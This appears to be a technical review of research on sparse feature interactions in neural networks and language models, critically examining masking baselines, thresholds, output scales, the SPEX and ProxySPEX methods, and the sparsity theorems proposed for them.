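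Strange inputs can make a network look simple as well as complicated. Sridhar and colleagues report that the bias depends strongly on the share of the input that is masked. If masking lowered the log odds by the square of that share, regardless of which words were hidden, the result would resemble the squared-fraction function described earlier, with 55 salient effects out of 1,024. None of these effects would involve more than two words or reflect what the words mean.

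A single correction that only rescales and shifts the log odds would leave a relative count unchanged, because it multiplies every effect by the same number. But Sridhar and colleagues got better results with a separate correction for each share of masked features, which could remove the artificial slope. Recounting a network's interactions after this kind of correction would show how many come from the masking.

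The Shanghai group's language experiments are less exposed to this problem than the medical tests, which masked up to 90% of the words. Ren and colleagues used prompts of at least 30 words and masked no more than ten, so at least two-thirds of each prompt stayed visible. This keeps the masked prompts closer to normal text, but it also means that each interaction is measured with the rest of the prompt present and may depend on it.

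### The choice of input units

The function v = 2·x1x2 + x3 + x3x4, where each x is 1 if a word is present and 0 if it is masked, has three interactions: +2 for words 1 and 2, +1 for word 3, and +1 for words 3 and 4. If we treat words 1 and 2 as one phrase and words 3 and 4 as another, each phrase adds 2 on its own and there is no interaction between them, so only single-variable effects remain. Pairing word 1 with word 3 and word 2 with word 4 instead gives +1 for the first phrase, 0 for the second and +3 for the interaction between them.

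Grouping words into one input unit can hide interactions among them, but it can never raise the maximum order, because k words belong to at most k groups. It lowers the order most when the grouped words are the ones that interact. Zhang and colleagues picked meaningful phrases by hand for their language models, and the words in such phrases are likely to interact. This makes the results easier to read, but a low order then means that each interaction involves few phrases, which is a weaker claim than that it involves few words.

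Keeping some words always visible also lowers the measured order. With words 2 and 4 always visible, the example becomes 2x1 + 2x3. A lemma in the paper by Ren and colleagues gives the general rule that the measured effect of a set is the sum of the full-input effects of that set joined with every subset of the always-visible words. If ten words of a 30-word prompt are variables and the other 20 stay visible, each measured effect is the sum of 2^20, or about a million, effects of the full prompt. Many of these may be zero, and others may cancel.

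The rule for selecting words makes this worse in one respect. Ren and colleagues excluded "stop words", common words that carry little meaning on their own, using a standard list from a widely used Python toolkit that includes "no" and "not". When "not" is always visible, its interaction with "good" shows up as a first-order effect of "good". Chen and colleagues also skipped words without clear meaning, reasoning that such words interact little with each other. For longer sentences, they then chose ten of the remaining words at random.

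For images, researchers usually favour the parts that matter when selecting input units. Chen and colleagues hand-labelled eight patches of 3 × 3 pixels on each digit, together covering about 9% of the picture. Zhang and colleagues took the ten most active blocks of an early feature map. High activation is a reasonable guide to importance, but the resulting counts apply to the busiest parts of an image, with the rest held fixed.

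Masking at an early layer also lets some information leak, because each cell of the feature map already depends on the pixels around it. In VGG-16, where each block is 44 pixels wide, a cell just outside a masked block can depend on the image up to about 6 pixels inside it. In ResNet-18, where the blocks are 40 pixels wide and the masking happens after more layers, the reach is about 20 pixels. Distant pixels usually have less influence than near ones, so the leak is smaller than these limits suggest, but this incomplete masking can still split high-order interactions into lower-order ones.

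The group has tested some of these choices. Chen and colleagues made every token a variable in 15-token movie-review sentences, which leaves no background and requires 32,768 masked versions of each sentence. The salient interactions still closely matched the outputs of a BERT model. This result is the best reply to the objection about visible words, but it covers only one small model on short sentences. They concede that in their other experiments the interactions explain only the selected variables, not all the logic behind an output.

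Ren and colleagues also enlarged the patches on the digits from 3 × 3 pixels to 5 × 5 and 7 × 7, and the interactions stayed sparse. This test is useful but relatively easy to pass, because interactions between small patches tend to become effects within a single larger patch. Finer units would be a harder test, but masking every combination of them soon takes too much computation.

### The threshold

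If effects fall off as 1/rank, the second largest is half the largest and the third is a third of it. A threshold at 10% of the largest effect then counts 10 interactions, one at 5% counts 20, and one at 1% counts 100. With 1,024 such effects, the 20 that pass the usual 5% threshold make up just under half of the total absolute strength. The count changes much less with the threshold if effects shrink exponentially. If they halve every five places, for instance, the same three thresholds give 17, 22 and 34.

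Ren and colleagues report that strengths below their threshold fall roughly exponentially, which suggests that their counts are closer to the stable case. They also argue that most effects below the threshold are truly zero, because an AND effect is computed by adding and subtracting many outputs, and a tiny non-zero result would be a rare coincidence.

That argument does not account for smooth functions. When the output is 1 − 0.8^k for k visible words, as in the earlier example, the effects shrink by a factor of five with each order and never reach zero, and this requires no coincidence. The group's procedure also removes small noise from the outputs before counting, which would be unnecessary if the unwanted effects were already zero. Reporting the count at several thresholds would show how much it depends on the threshold for any given network. The sorted curves of effect sizes in these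 papers come close to showing this, but they average over many inputs.

Another weakness of a threshold tied to the largest effect is that a change in that one effect can change whether the others are counted. If an input has one effect of 10 and fifty effects of 0.4, the 5% threshold is 0.5 and the count is 1. If the largest effect were 5 instead, the threshold would be 0.25 and the count would be 51.

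Zhang and colleagues avoid this by using an absolute threshold for each model, set at 2% of the average change in output between the full and the fully masked input. The two rules agree when an input's largest effect is 40% of that average change. If effects fall as 1/rank, the older rule always gives a count of 20. The newer rule gives 50 if the largest effect equals the average change, and only 10 if it is a fifth of it. If masking an input barely changes the output, that input also tends to look sparse under the newer rule, because all its effects are small.

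The averages of 29 to 51 from Ren and colleagues and the range of 10 to 79 from Zhang and colleagues therefore aren't directly comparable. Another difference is that only the later study counted OR interactions. Thresholds also vary within papers. Ren and colleagues used 5% for their language models but 10% for a small network trained on a table of TV news data. They also dropped a sentence if masking all ten words lowered the log odds by less than 1 for OPT, 2 for LLaMA or 3 for Aquila, so the three averages come from sentences filtered with different cutoffs. Li and Zhang raised their threshold from 5% to 10% when they looked for interactions that recur across inputs, though they give the 5% results in an appendix.

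### The output scale

Suppose a classifier starts at even odds and each of two words adds 2 to the log odds. The log odds are 0 with neither word, 2 with either word alone and 4 with both, so there is no pair interaction. The corresponding probabilities are 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98. On the probability scale, each word has an effect of +0.38 and the pair has an interaction of −0.28, because adding the second word raises the probability by only 0.10.

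A different starting point reverses the sign of the interaction. If the log odds start at −6 and each word adds 3, the probability is 0.002 with neither word, 0.047 with either word alone and 0.5 with both. Each word alone adds only 0.045, but together they add a further 0.41, which looks like a strong AND interaction. With ten such words, the log odds have only ten first-order effects, but the probabilities generally have effects of every order.

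Most of the AND–OR studies use log odds, which is sensible because independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale. Logistic regression relies on the same property. But the finding that interactions are low-order then applies to log odds, and the same network may have much more complicated interactions when the output is a probability, such as the probability of a wrong diagnosis.

The log-odds scale also gives a lot of weight to unlikely answers. A fall in probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 changes the log odds by 4.6, as much as a fall from 0.99 to 0.5. When a language model predicts one word out of tens of thousands, heavy masking can easily push the original word's probability this low. A high R² on log odds may partly reflect how well the surrogate separates very unlikely answers from extremely unlikely ones.

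Some studies instead use logits, the raw scores a network computes for each class before turning them into probabilities. Chen and colleagues used logits for digits and log odds for text, while Zhang and colleagues allow either but used log odds. With two classes, the log odds are the difference between the two logits. With more classes, an interaction can appear on one scale but not the other. Suppose the correct class has a fixed logit of 0, one word raises a second class's logit from 0 to 3, and another word does the same for a third class. No logit contains a pair interaction. But each word contributes −2.36 to the log odds of the correct class and the pair contributes +1.71, because raising one of the other classes' logits lowers the log odds less when the other is already high.

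An interaction in a single logit may have no effect on any prediction. Adding the same number to every class's logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and that number could differ from one masked input to the next. Log odds don't have this ambiguity, so they are better than logits for classifiers with many classes.

### Findings that survive changed settings

The finding most robust to these choices is that networks' outputs on masked inputs are highly structured. Studies have found short lists of salient interactions using means, zeros, centres and special tokens as baselines, but mostly on different networks and tasks, so nobody can separate the baseline's influence from the task's. Studies have also found short lists with larger patches and with every token masked in turn. In the three language models that Ren and colleagues measured, only about 3% to 5% of AND effects were salient,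 compared with the two-thirds expected from patternless outputs. A moderate change of threshold wouldn't close that gap.

The evidence that the interactions are low-order is weaker. Weak masking, hand-picked phrases and a permanently visible background can all lower the measured order, so their errors tend to add up. The 15-token test removes two of these influences, so it is better evidence about order than the much larger studies with ten chosen variables.

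The identity of the interactions is the least reliable result. When Chen and colleagues reran their search from different starting values, the two lists of the 100 largest AND interactions overlapped by 11% in the smaller of two BERT models and 18% in the larger. The OR lists overlapped by 16% and 21%. Ten variables give 1,024 possible sets, so two lists of 100 drawn at random would overlap by about 10%.

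## Measurements on language-model inputs of hundreds of words

A 300-word film review has 2^300 masked versions, a 91-digit number, so nobody can run a model on all of them. Looking only at small groups of words still leaves 44,850 pairs, about 4.5 million triples and about 20 billion groups of five, and an ordinary regression needs a separate coefficient for each. In their tests of SPEX, Kang and colleagues could fit every pair only for inputs with fewer than 64 parts.

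SPEX and ProxySPEX, the Berkeley group's two methods, assume that only a few Fourier coefficients are large. They search for those coefficients instead of listing the groups, and build a surrogate from the ones they find. The researchers then test the surrogate on masked inputs they didn't use to fit it, which wasn't possible in the exhaustive studies. If the sparsity assumption is wrong, the surrogate should predict badly.

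### How SPEX finds the large coefficients

SPEX keeps or masks words in groups, so that many coefficients merge into a few totals. For example, suppose an input has four words, with words 1 and 2 always kept or masked together, and likewise words 3 and 4. There are then four masked versions instead of 16, and their outputs can't separate the coefficients of words 1 and 2. The four outputs yield four totals, each the sum of four of the 16 coefficients. One total is F({1}) + F({2}) + F({1,3,4}) + F({2,3,4}). If the function is sparse, usually at most one of these four coefficients is large, and the total is close to it.

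To identify the large coefficient, SPEX reruns the same masks with some words flipped between kept and masked. Flipping word 1 reverses the sign of every coefficient whose set includes word 1. If the total changes sign when word 1 flips, and also when word 3 flips, the large coefficient must belong to {1,3,4}.

Flipping one word at a time would take 300 rounds for a 300-word review. SPEX instead flips groups of words chosen with a BCH code, an error-correcting code for recovering messages sent over noisy channels. Here the message is the list of words in the set, and the noise comes from the smaller coefficients in the same total. This takes 45 rounds, plus one without flips. Each round has 256 masks, and SPEX repeats the design with three different random ways of tying words, so it runs the model 3 × 256 × 46 = 35,328 times. After decoding a coefficient, SPEX subtracts it from the totals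 in all three designs, which can make other coefficients decodable.

### How ProxySPEX uses decision trees

ProxySPEX keeps or masks each word at random and fits gradient-boosted decision trees to the model's outputs. Each tree checks whether particular words are visible, one after another, and then returns a number. Boosting adds up many trees, each fitted to the errors remaining from the earlier ones.

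A tree's Fourier coefficients can be calculated from the bottom up. Suppose a tree for the "never fails" example splits on "never" first and "fails" second. On the branch where "never" is masked, the outputs are 0 and −1, which gives a constant of −0.5 and a coefficient of 0.5 for "fails". On the other branch, the outputs are −1 and +1, which gives a constant of 0 and a coefficient of −1. Averaging the two branches gives the coefficients without "never": a constant of −0.25, and −0.25 for "fails". Subtracting the second branch's values from the first's and halving the results gives the coefficients with "never": −0.25 for the word alone and 0.75 for the pair. These match the values calculated earlier from the definition. ProxySPEX does this for every tree, adds up the results, keeps the largest coefficients and refits their weights if that improves the predictions.

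Trees are built one split at a time, so they detect an interaction between two words most easily when at least one of the words also has an effect on its own. Butler and colleagues tested the method on artificial functions built from ten random groups of five variables, with no effects from smaller groups, and the trees did worse.

### The experiments

| Task | Model | Input variables | SPEX inputs | ProxySPEX inputs |
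| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment of film reviews | DistilBERT | words | 160 reviews of 8 to 2,047 words | 20 reviews of 256 to 512 words |
| DROP: counting, adding or sorting facts in a passage | Llama | words | 100 passages of up to 1,023 words | 50 passages of 256 to 512 words |
| HotpotQA: combining facts from several Wikipedia articles | Llama | sentences | 100 questions with 8 to 127 sentences | 50 questions with 64 to 128 sentences |
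| Matching photographs with captions | CLIP | image patches and words | none | 50 pairs with 60 to 85 parts |

For the reviews, v is the logit of the positive class. For the two question-answering tasks, v is the likelihood of the original answer. For CLIP, v measures how well the model distinguishes the correct pairing from others.

Kang and colleagues scored each surrogate on 10,000 random maskings per input. The table below gives their average R² next to that of the better of two additive surrogates, which have one effect per word or sentence and no interactions. The "all pairs" column is for a surrogate that also has an effect for every pair.

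| Input | Additive R² | All pairs R² | SPEX R² | Terms in SPEX |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviews, 16–31 words | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 209 |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 150 |
| Reviews, 128–255 words | 0.63 | – | 0.82 | 114 |
| Reviews, 256–511 words | 0.62 | – | 0.76 | 100 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | – | 0.71 | 82 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 77 |
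| DROP, 128–255 words | 0.43 | – | 0.67 | 59 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.44 | – | 0.48 | 57 |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 96 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 79 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | – | 0.63 | 73 |

The fit is excellent for short reviews and gets steadily worse as reviews get longer. On the question-answering tasks, it usually leaves a third or more of the variance unexplained. The networks may be less sparse on these inputs, or SPEX may miss more coefficients when there are more words and each has a smaller effect.

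The results for the longest reviews may also be weaker evidence about the effect of length than they seem, because the standard version of DistilBERT accepts at most 512 tokens. Unless the researchers worked around this limit, at least half the words in reviews of 1,024 words or more had no effect on the output.

ProxySPEX reached the same R² as SPEX on reviews and captions with about a tenth as many model runs. Butler and colleagues tested it with 2 to 8 times n·log2(n) masks, where n is the number of words, or about 4,900 to 19,700 masks for 300 words. On average, ProxySPEX's R² was about 15% to 25% higher than that of an additive surrogate fitted with LASSO. ProxySPEX kept improving as the number of masks grew, even after the additive surrogate had stopped. Outside the review task, SPEX generally did not outperform the additive surrogate with so few masks.

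### How much an additive surrogate explains

On long inputs, additive effects account for most of the R² that SPEX reaches. They account for 0.62 of 0.76 in reviews of 256 to 511 words, and for 0.44 of 0.48 in DROP passages of the same length. Interactions matter much more in short DROP passages, where they double R² from 0.29 to 0.58. The reported improvement of about 20% therefore fits the long reviews, but the improvement is much smaller in long DROP passages and much larger in short ones.

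The comparison on long inputs helps answer one objection to the Shanghai group's results, which is that with ten words, even the squared fraction of visible words looked sparse and low-order. With 300 words, random masks nearly always keep between about 125 and 175 of them. Over that range the squared fraction is almost linear, so an additive surrogate would explain about 99.8% of its variance. A smooth rise in confidence as more words appear therefore can't explain the 14 points that SPEX gains over the additive surrogate on long reviews. That gain must come from something more specific, such as particular combinations of words.

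The network's additive effects could still be mostly artefacts of masking. If each "unknown word" token shifted DistilBERT's output slightly towards negative, an additive surrogate would fit those shifts well.

Some tasks don't need interactions. The 2026 paper *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* studied attention heads (internal components of a language model) instead of words, and found that an additive method worked about as well as ProxySPEX. However, the comparison used only a tenth of ProxySPEX's original number of runs.

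### How few terms are enough

Butler and colleagues found that about 200 Fourier coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full tree surrogate on reviews and captions. This shows that the surrogate is easy to compress, but not that 200 terms can match the network. The result is still strong for reviews of 256 to 512 words, because an additive surrogate with one term per word would have more than 200 terms. SPEX did even better on reviews of over 1,000 words, where its 82 terms predicted the outputs more accurately than an additive surrogate with one term per word.

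Kang and colleagues also report that only about 10^−100 percent of the coefficients in their surrogates are non-zero. This percentage is tiny mostly because the number of possible coefficients, 2^n, is so large. For a 300-word review, 100 terms are about 5 × 10^−89 of the possible total. A function with a different effect for every word and every pair of words would not be considered simple, but its 45,150 terms would still be only about 2 × 10^−86 of the total. The number of terms and the R² are much more informative about sparsity than the percentage.

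The percentage also describes the surrogate, not the network. The surrogate omits every coefficient that SPEX doesn't decode. When R² is 0.76, the omitted coefficients together account for 24% of the variance, which could come from a few hundred medium-sized effects or millions of tiny ones.

### What the measurements say about order

SPEX can't give an unbiased estimate of how many words interact, because Kang and colleagues set its error-correcting code to handle groups of up to about five. They chose this setting because most large coefficients involve fewer than five variables, so the absence of larger groups from the results isn't separate evidence for that pattern. The code works reliably when the size of the group plus the number of misread signs is no more than five. It can recover a pair even if noise has reversed three of the signs, but a group of five only if every sign is correct.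 SPEX also retries the most doubtful signs, so it tolerates somewhat more noise than this limit implies.

ProxySPEX has no fixed limit on how many inputs can interact, since the settings tried included unlimited tree depth. But a few thousand masks aren't enough to identify an arbitrary one of the 20 billion possible groups of five. The trees will find such a group only if smaller groups within it also have effects that guide the splits.

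R² gives firmer evidence. Parities are orthonormal, so a surrogate with terms of degree five or less can't have an R² higher than the share of the variance those terms carry. An R² of 0.97 on short reviews therefore means that these terms carry at least 97% of the variance. For long DROP passages, the guaranteed share is only 48%, and the rest could be of any degree.

The clearest evidence comes from the shortest inputs, where Kang and colleagues could fit every group of up to four parts. They had enough masks to cover most or all of the possible maskings, so a low score can't simply result from too little data:

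| Largest group allowed | Reviews, 8–15 words | HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.84 |

Single words and pairs explain nearly all the variance in short reviews, but in HotpotQA about a sixth remains unexplained even with every group of four sentences included. Some of this could be patternless variation, which the Fourier basis spreads over coefficients of every degree. The remainder is still surprisingly large, because treating whole sentences as units should hide interactions among the words inside them. Low-order interactions seem to be a property of some tasks more than a general rule about language models.

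### The hierarchy finding

Butler and colleagues report that when a set of words has a large interaction, its subsets usually have large effects too. They took the k largest Fourier coefficients, removed one word at a time from each coefficient's set of words, and calculated how often the smaller set was also among the top k. For {"never", "fails"}, for example, they checked for {"never"} and {"fails"}. On average, more than 80% of the smaller sets were among the top k.

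That number includes single words, which makes it less impressive. Removing the word from a single-word set leaves the empty set, which corresponds to the constant term, so every single word scores 100% if the constant is on the list. A list with the constant, 79 single words and 20 pairs would reach 80% even if none of the pairs' words appeared on it separately.

A second measure mostly rules this out. Close to 100% of the listed sets could be built one word at a time without leaving the list, so nearly every listed pair must contain at least one listed word. With captions, however, this could easily happen by chance. The inputs have only 60 to 85 parts, so a list of 200 coefficients has room for each part on its own, and if it included them all, every pair would pass. A good check would be to replace the words in each interaction with random words from the same input and see how far the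 rates fall.

Hierarchy in the Fourier basis also doesn't require hierarchy among AND effects. A single AND produces equal Fourier coefficients for all its subsets, so a network that responded to a complete phrase but not to any part of it would score 100% on all the measures. The finding is expected if networks mostly respond to ANDs and ORs of a few words, as the Shanghai group reports, but it doesn't show that they build complex effects from simpler ones.

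The sample was also small and may not be typical. Butler and colleagues ran SPEX on 20 samples until R² exceeded 0.9, whereas the average R² for reviews of similar length in the earlier SPEX experiments was 0.76. They may have used more masks or more predictable inputs. Nobody has measured the hierarchy on the question-answering tasks, where SPEX fits worst and unusual interactions would be most likely. The success of ProxySPEX on those tasks is indirect evidence for some hierarchy, since its trees depend on it, but only for the part of the variance that the trees explain.

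### From random masks to the full input

A high R² means that a surrogate predicts the model's output well on text with about half its words missing. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, argue that heavy masking makes images unrecognisable and captions ambiguous. They fitted surrogates with single and pairwise effects to CLIP and a similar model. Their method keeps each part of the input with an adjustable probability p. At p = 0.5 it weights all masks equally, as the Berkeley R² does, and higher values give more weight to nearly complete inputs. Scoring SPEX's surrogates at p = 0.9 would show whether their interactions still predict the output when about 270 of 300 words are visible.

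The Berkeley group ran one kind of test close to the full input. They used each surrogate to choose the few words whose removal should change the output most, then removed only those words and measured the change. On long inputs, SPEX chose more influential words than the additive methods, and removing ProxySPEX's choices changed the output over 20% more than removing LASSO's. These results show that the interactions help identify important words in nearly complete text, but the test doesn't check whether the surrogate predicts the size of the change.

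In another test, Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, a small proprietary OpenAI model, a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people. They asked whether it is true that you should not pull the lever, and the model answered wrongly 92% of the time. SPEX found a strong interaction among both uses of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", which pushed the model towards the wrong answer. Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) report in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* that changing "trolley" to "tram" or "streetcar" had little effect, but replacing all four words with synonyms brought the failure rate close to zero.

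This is useful evidence because the altered prompts are normal English, so strange masked text can't explain the result. But "pulling" and "lever" might account for the whole improvement. Replacing only those two words would show whether the interaction with "trolley" matters.

For HotpotQA, Kang and colleagues compared the interactions each method found with the sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. SPEX recovered more of the marked sentences than the other interaction methods did. In one 128-sentence example, its strongest third-order interaction consisted of exactly the three marked sentences. Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, point out that the annotators listed the sentences without indicating which ones work together. The comparison therefore shows that SPEX finds relevant sentences, but it can't confirm that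 the model combines them as the interaction suggests.

Although Yu helped develop SPEX, Sanchez and Yu rate the evidence for it as partial on three of their five criteria and unaddressed on the other two. One of the unaddressed criteria includes whether similar inputs produce similar explanations. They also say that researchers have tested SPEX on only a handful of datasets and that its interactions are hard to interpret.

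### Independent tests and larger models

The closest thing to an independent test comes from researchers in Munich, Warsaw and elsewhere. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, also fit boosted trees to masked outputs, but they calculate interactions from the trees more efficiently and can add a correction for the trees' errors. Across 54 datasets, their method was more accurate than ProxySPEX. It also needed far fewer model runs than ProxySPEX to reach a good fit on CLIP. (They calculate R² for CLIP without subtracting the mean output, so their values aren't comparable with the Berkeley group's.)

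The study supports the general approach of fitting trees to masked outputs, but it doesn't replicate the findings on long text. Its only language task uses film reviews divided into 14 parts. Its inputs with over 1,000 variables are all tabular, and the models it explains there are boosted trees, which should be easy to imitate with other trees. Thies and colleagues acknowledge this advantage and report that their method also does well on other kinds of models.

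The analysis also shows why it is hard to rule out high-order interactions in long inputs. The correction for the trees' errors is reliable for groups of up to k variables only with far more than n^(k−1) model runs, where n is the number of variables. With 300 words, that means well over 90,000 runs for triples and well over 8 billion for groups of five. If the trees miss an interaction among many words, this sampling won't find it either.

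The models in the Berkeley experiments are small by current standards. DistilBERT has about 66 million parameters. Kang and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for question answering, with its weights rounded to 8 bits. Butler and colleagues name 8-billion-parameter versions in their main text, but their appendix lists the 3-billion one. The case studies add a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images and GPT-4o mini, whose size OpenAI hasn't published. No R² values are given for these two cases, so they don't show that a sparse surrogate fits either model well.

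None of these studies tested a frontier model from 2025 or 2026. The evidence about long inputs comes from small models. Qin and colleagues measured models with up to 72 billion parameters, but on short multiple-choice questions.

These measurements also leave out long reasoning. The prompts for HotpotQA and DROP included an instruction to keep answers as short as possible, so v measured the likelihood of a few words. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers may reason differently each time a word is masked. If it generated new reasoning for every mask, SPEX would need over 350 million tokens to analyse one 300-word prompt. Researchers could instead hold the original reasoning fixed and measure only the final answer, but that reasoning might already contain facts masked in the prompt.

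The interactions might also not be sparse on such tasks. Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail when they aren't, and Butler and colleagues say that when the trees fit poorly, the interactions may not represent the model's reasoning. A low R² on new masks would reveal either failure, but it wouldn't show whether the model was using many small interactions, a few very large groups, or something else.

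## Proofs that sparsity follows from how outputs respond to masking

A 300-word review contains too many groups of words to check by experiment, but a proof could in principle cover them all. Zhang's group in Shanghai has published two theorems of this kind, one by Ren and colleagues at a 2024 conference and one by Zhang and colleagues in 2026. Both use the curve of a network's average output as more of the input becomes visible. They show that if this curve is well behaved, few interactions can be large.

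### From average outputs to order sums

Let ū(m) be the average of v(S) − v(∅) over all masks that keep exactly m of the n variables. Let A(k) be the sum of all AND effects of order k, and let C(n,k) be the number of ways to choose k things from n. The output on a masked input is the fully masked output plus the effect of every group that is completely visible. Among the masks that keep m variables, any given group of k is completely visible in a share C(m,k)/C(n,k), so

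ū(m) = Σ A(k) · C(m,k)/C(n,k),

where the sum runs over k from 1 to m.

Ren and colleagues give an example with five words and the output v = x1x2x3 + x1x2 + x2x3 + x2 + x3, where each x is 1 if the word is visible and 0 if it is masked. The output has two single-word effects, two pairwise effects and one three-word effect, each equal to +1, so A(1) = 2, A(2) = 2 and A(3) = 1. With two words visible, the formula gives an average output of 2 × 2/5 + 2 × 1/10 = 1. With three visible, it gives 1.9. The paper reports 1.8 because it lists 0 instead of 1 for one of the ten masks. The average rises even though words 4 and 5 have no effect and some masks that leave three words visible give a lower output than some that leave two.

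The formula can also be inverted to recover the order sums from the averages. The averages for zero to five visible words are 0, 0.4, 1, 1.9, 3.2 and 5. The differences between neighbouring averages start at 0.4, the second differences start at 0.2, and the third differences start at 0.1. All higher differences are zero. Multiplying these three starting values by the number of single words (5), pairs (10) and triples (10) recovers the order sums 2, 2 and 1. The n + 1 averages therefore determine every order sum, but not the individual effects.

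To get from order sums to a count, the proofs need to know how far positive and negative effects cancel. The cancellation ratio η(k) is A(k) divided by the sum of the absolute sizes of all order-k effects. Its size is 1 if all those effects have the same sign and 0 if they cancel completely. If R(k) effects of order k reach a threshold τ, their absolute sizes add up to at least τ·R(k), so

R(k) ≤ |A(k)| / (τ·|η(k)|).

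Suppose each of ten words adds 0.1 and there are no interactions. Then A(1) = 1 and η(1) = 1, and a threshold at 5% of the largest effect is 0.005. The bound is 200, although only ten effects exist, because it is calculated as if every salient effect were exactly at the threshold.

### The assumptions of the 2024 theorem

Ren and colleagues make three assumptions about a network and an input:

- There are no AND interactions above some maximum order.
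- The average output ū(m) never falls as more variables become visible.
- The average doesn't fall too steeply under masking: ū(m′) ≥ (m′/m)^p · ū(m) whenever m′ is at most m, for some positive exponent p.

They also give a stronger form of the assumption about order, in which all derivatives of the network's output above the maximum order are zero. The stronger form implies the weaker one because the AND effect of a set equals the sum of all the Taylor-series terms that involve every variable in the set and no other variables. A term involving ten variables, for example, contains a derivative of order ten or higher. Many networks are piecewise linear and don't have such derivatives in the strict sense, but the proof needs only the weaker form.

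They defend the assumption by arguing that an AND over 100 variables would disappear if any one of them were masked, and that such a fragile pattern would usually result from overfitting. They also report that high-order effects were close to zero in OPT, LLaMA and Aquila. However, they took those measurements after removing noise and letting OR interactions explain part of the output. Expressing an OR over many words using only ANDs requires AND effects of every order up to the number of words, so high-order effects could be larger in the AND-only description to which the theorem applies.

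This assumption alone can rule out most interactions. With ten variables and a maximum order of three, only 175 of the 1,023 non-empty groups can have any effect, even before the other two assumptions are applied. The theorem also can't serve as evidence that interactions are low-order, since it assumes they are. In their experiments, however, Ren and colleagues set the maximum order to nine for ten variables, which excludes only the interaction among all ten words.

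The exponent p sets how much of the output must remain, on average, when words are masked. If p is 1, showing half the words must produce at least half of the full rise in output, on average. At p = 1.5 the minimum is 35%, and at p = 10 it is 0.1%. Any curve that never falls and is above zero from the first visible word satisfies the assumption for some p, so the assumption is informative only through the value of p. Ren and colleagues measured exponents of around 0.9 to 1.5 in the three language models, far below those of their network trained on parity. They acknowledge that they can't guarantee a small p for every network, but say the theorem is meant to identify conditions that lead to sparsity, and that most classification tasks meet them.

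Between 84.5% and 89.9% of sentences had averages that never fell. Ren and colleagues attribute the exceptions to incomplete training on very diverse text, but didn't check whether they become rarer as training continues. The exceptions were less sparse than the other sentences but still far from dense, so sparsity doesn't require averages that never fall. Even a function with a single AND effect between two words breaks the assumptions, because no word raises the output on its own, which makes ū(1) zero.

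### The bound and the measured counts

The assumption about masking implies that ū(m) is at most m^p times ū(1). Every average therefore lies between 0 and n^p·ū(1), and because the averages determine the order sums, this restricts the order sums too. The theorem states that

R(k) ≤ ū(1) · |λ·n^(p+δ) + …| / (τ·|η(k)|),

where λ lies between −1 and 1, δ is a correction to the exponent, and the dots stand for lower powers of n. If δ is small and effects don't cancel, the number of salient interactions of each order grows only a little faster than n, while the number of possible groups grows like n^k.

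| Network | Salient AND effects | Upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OPT-1.3B | 29 | 198 |
| LLaMA-7B | 51 | 293 |
| Aquila-7B | 30 | 184 |
| Small network on TV news data | 54 | 229 |

These are averages over inputs with ten variables, and the individual bounds vary widely. LLaMA's bounds have a standard deviation of 287, so at least one sentence must have a bound above 570.

The comparison is a weaker test than it seems. By definition, A(k)/η(k) is the total absolute strength of the order-k effects, so if a network's own measured values go into the formula, the bound is the total strength of all effects divided by the threshold. No function can have more salient effects than that, so the counts could not have exceeded the bounds.

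The size of the bound is more informative. A bound of 198 with a 5% threshold means that the strengths of all the effects add up to only about ten times the strength of the largest one. For patternless outputs, the same calculation gives a bound of roughly 2,000, which is more than the total number of effects. The low bounds therefore confirm that the networks' outputs are structured, but this result comes from measurement and doesn't depend on the three assumptions.

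### A dense function that meets all three assumptions

The theorem's weak point is δ. The proof limits δ with a formula that divides by another quantity, but shows only that this quantity isn't zero. If that quantity is tiny, δ can be large and the theorem's bound can exceed the number of possible groups.

This can happen with exponents like those of real language models. Suppose the output depends only on how many of ten words are visible, and takes the values in this table:

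| Number of words k | Output with k words visible | AND effect of each group of k | Number of groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.20 | −0.10 | 45 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 120 |
| 4 | 0.40 | −0.40 | 210 |
| 5 | 0.525 | 0.775 | 252 |
| 6 | 0.65 | −1.40 | 210 |
| 7 | 0.70 | 2.275 | 120 |
| 8 | 0.85 | −3.15 | 45 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 3.15 | 10 |
| 10 | 1.05 | 0 | 1 |

The output rises at every step, satisfies the masking assumption with p = 1.5, and has no interaction above order nine, the limit in the experiments. All effects of the same order are equal, so nothing cancels within an order. Yet 967 of the 1,024 effects exceed 5% of the largest. The theorem still holds because δ is about 1.8, but the resulting bound is over 6,000.

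The density comes from small deviations in the outputs, which stay within 0.025 of a straight line. The AND formula magnifies these deviations at high orders. The group's noise removal could shift each output by up to 4% of the full change, or 0.042 here, which is enough to remove the deviations and leave little more than ten equal single-word effects. In a case like this, the sparsity that researchers would report comes from the error tolerance, which isn't part of the 2024 theorem.

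### The 2026 version

Zhang and colleagues build the tolerance into their theorem and drop the assumption about maximum order. They rescale the output so that v(∅) = 0 and v(N) is below 1, and write v̄(k) for the average output with k variables visible. Two criteria remain. The average must rise with every additional variable (monotonicity), and its slope must not change too abruptly (smoothness):

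|v̄(k+2) − 2v̄(k+1) + v̄(k)| ≤ c/n for every k, where c is a chosen constant.

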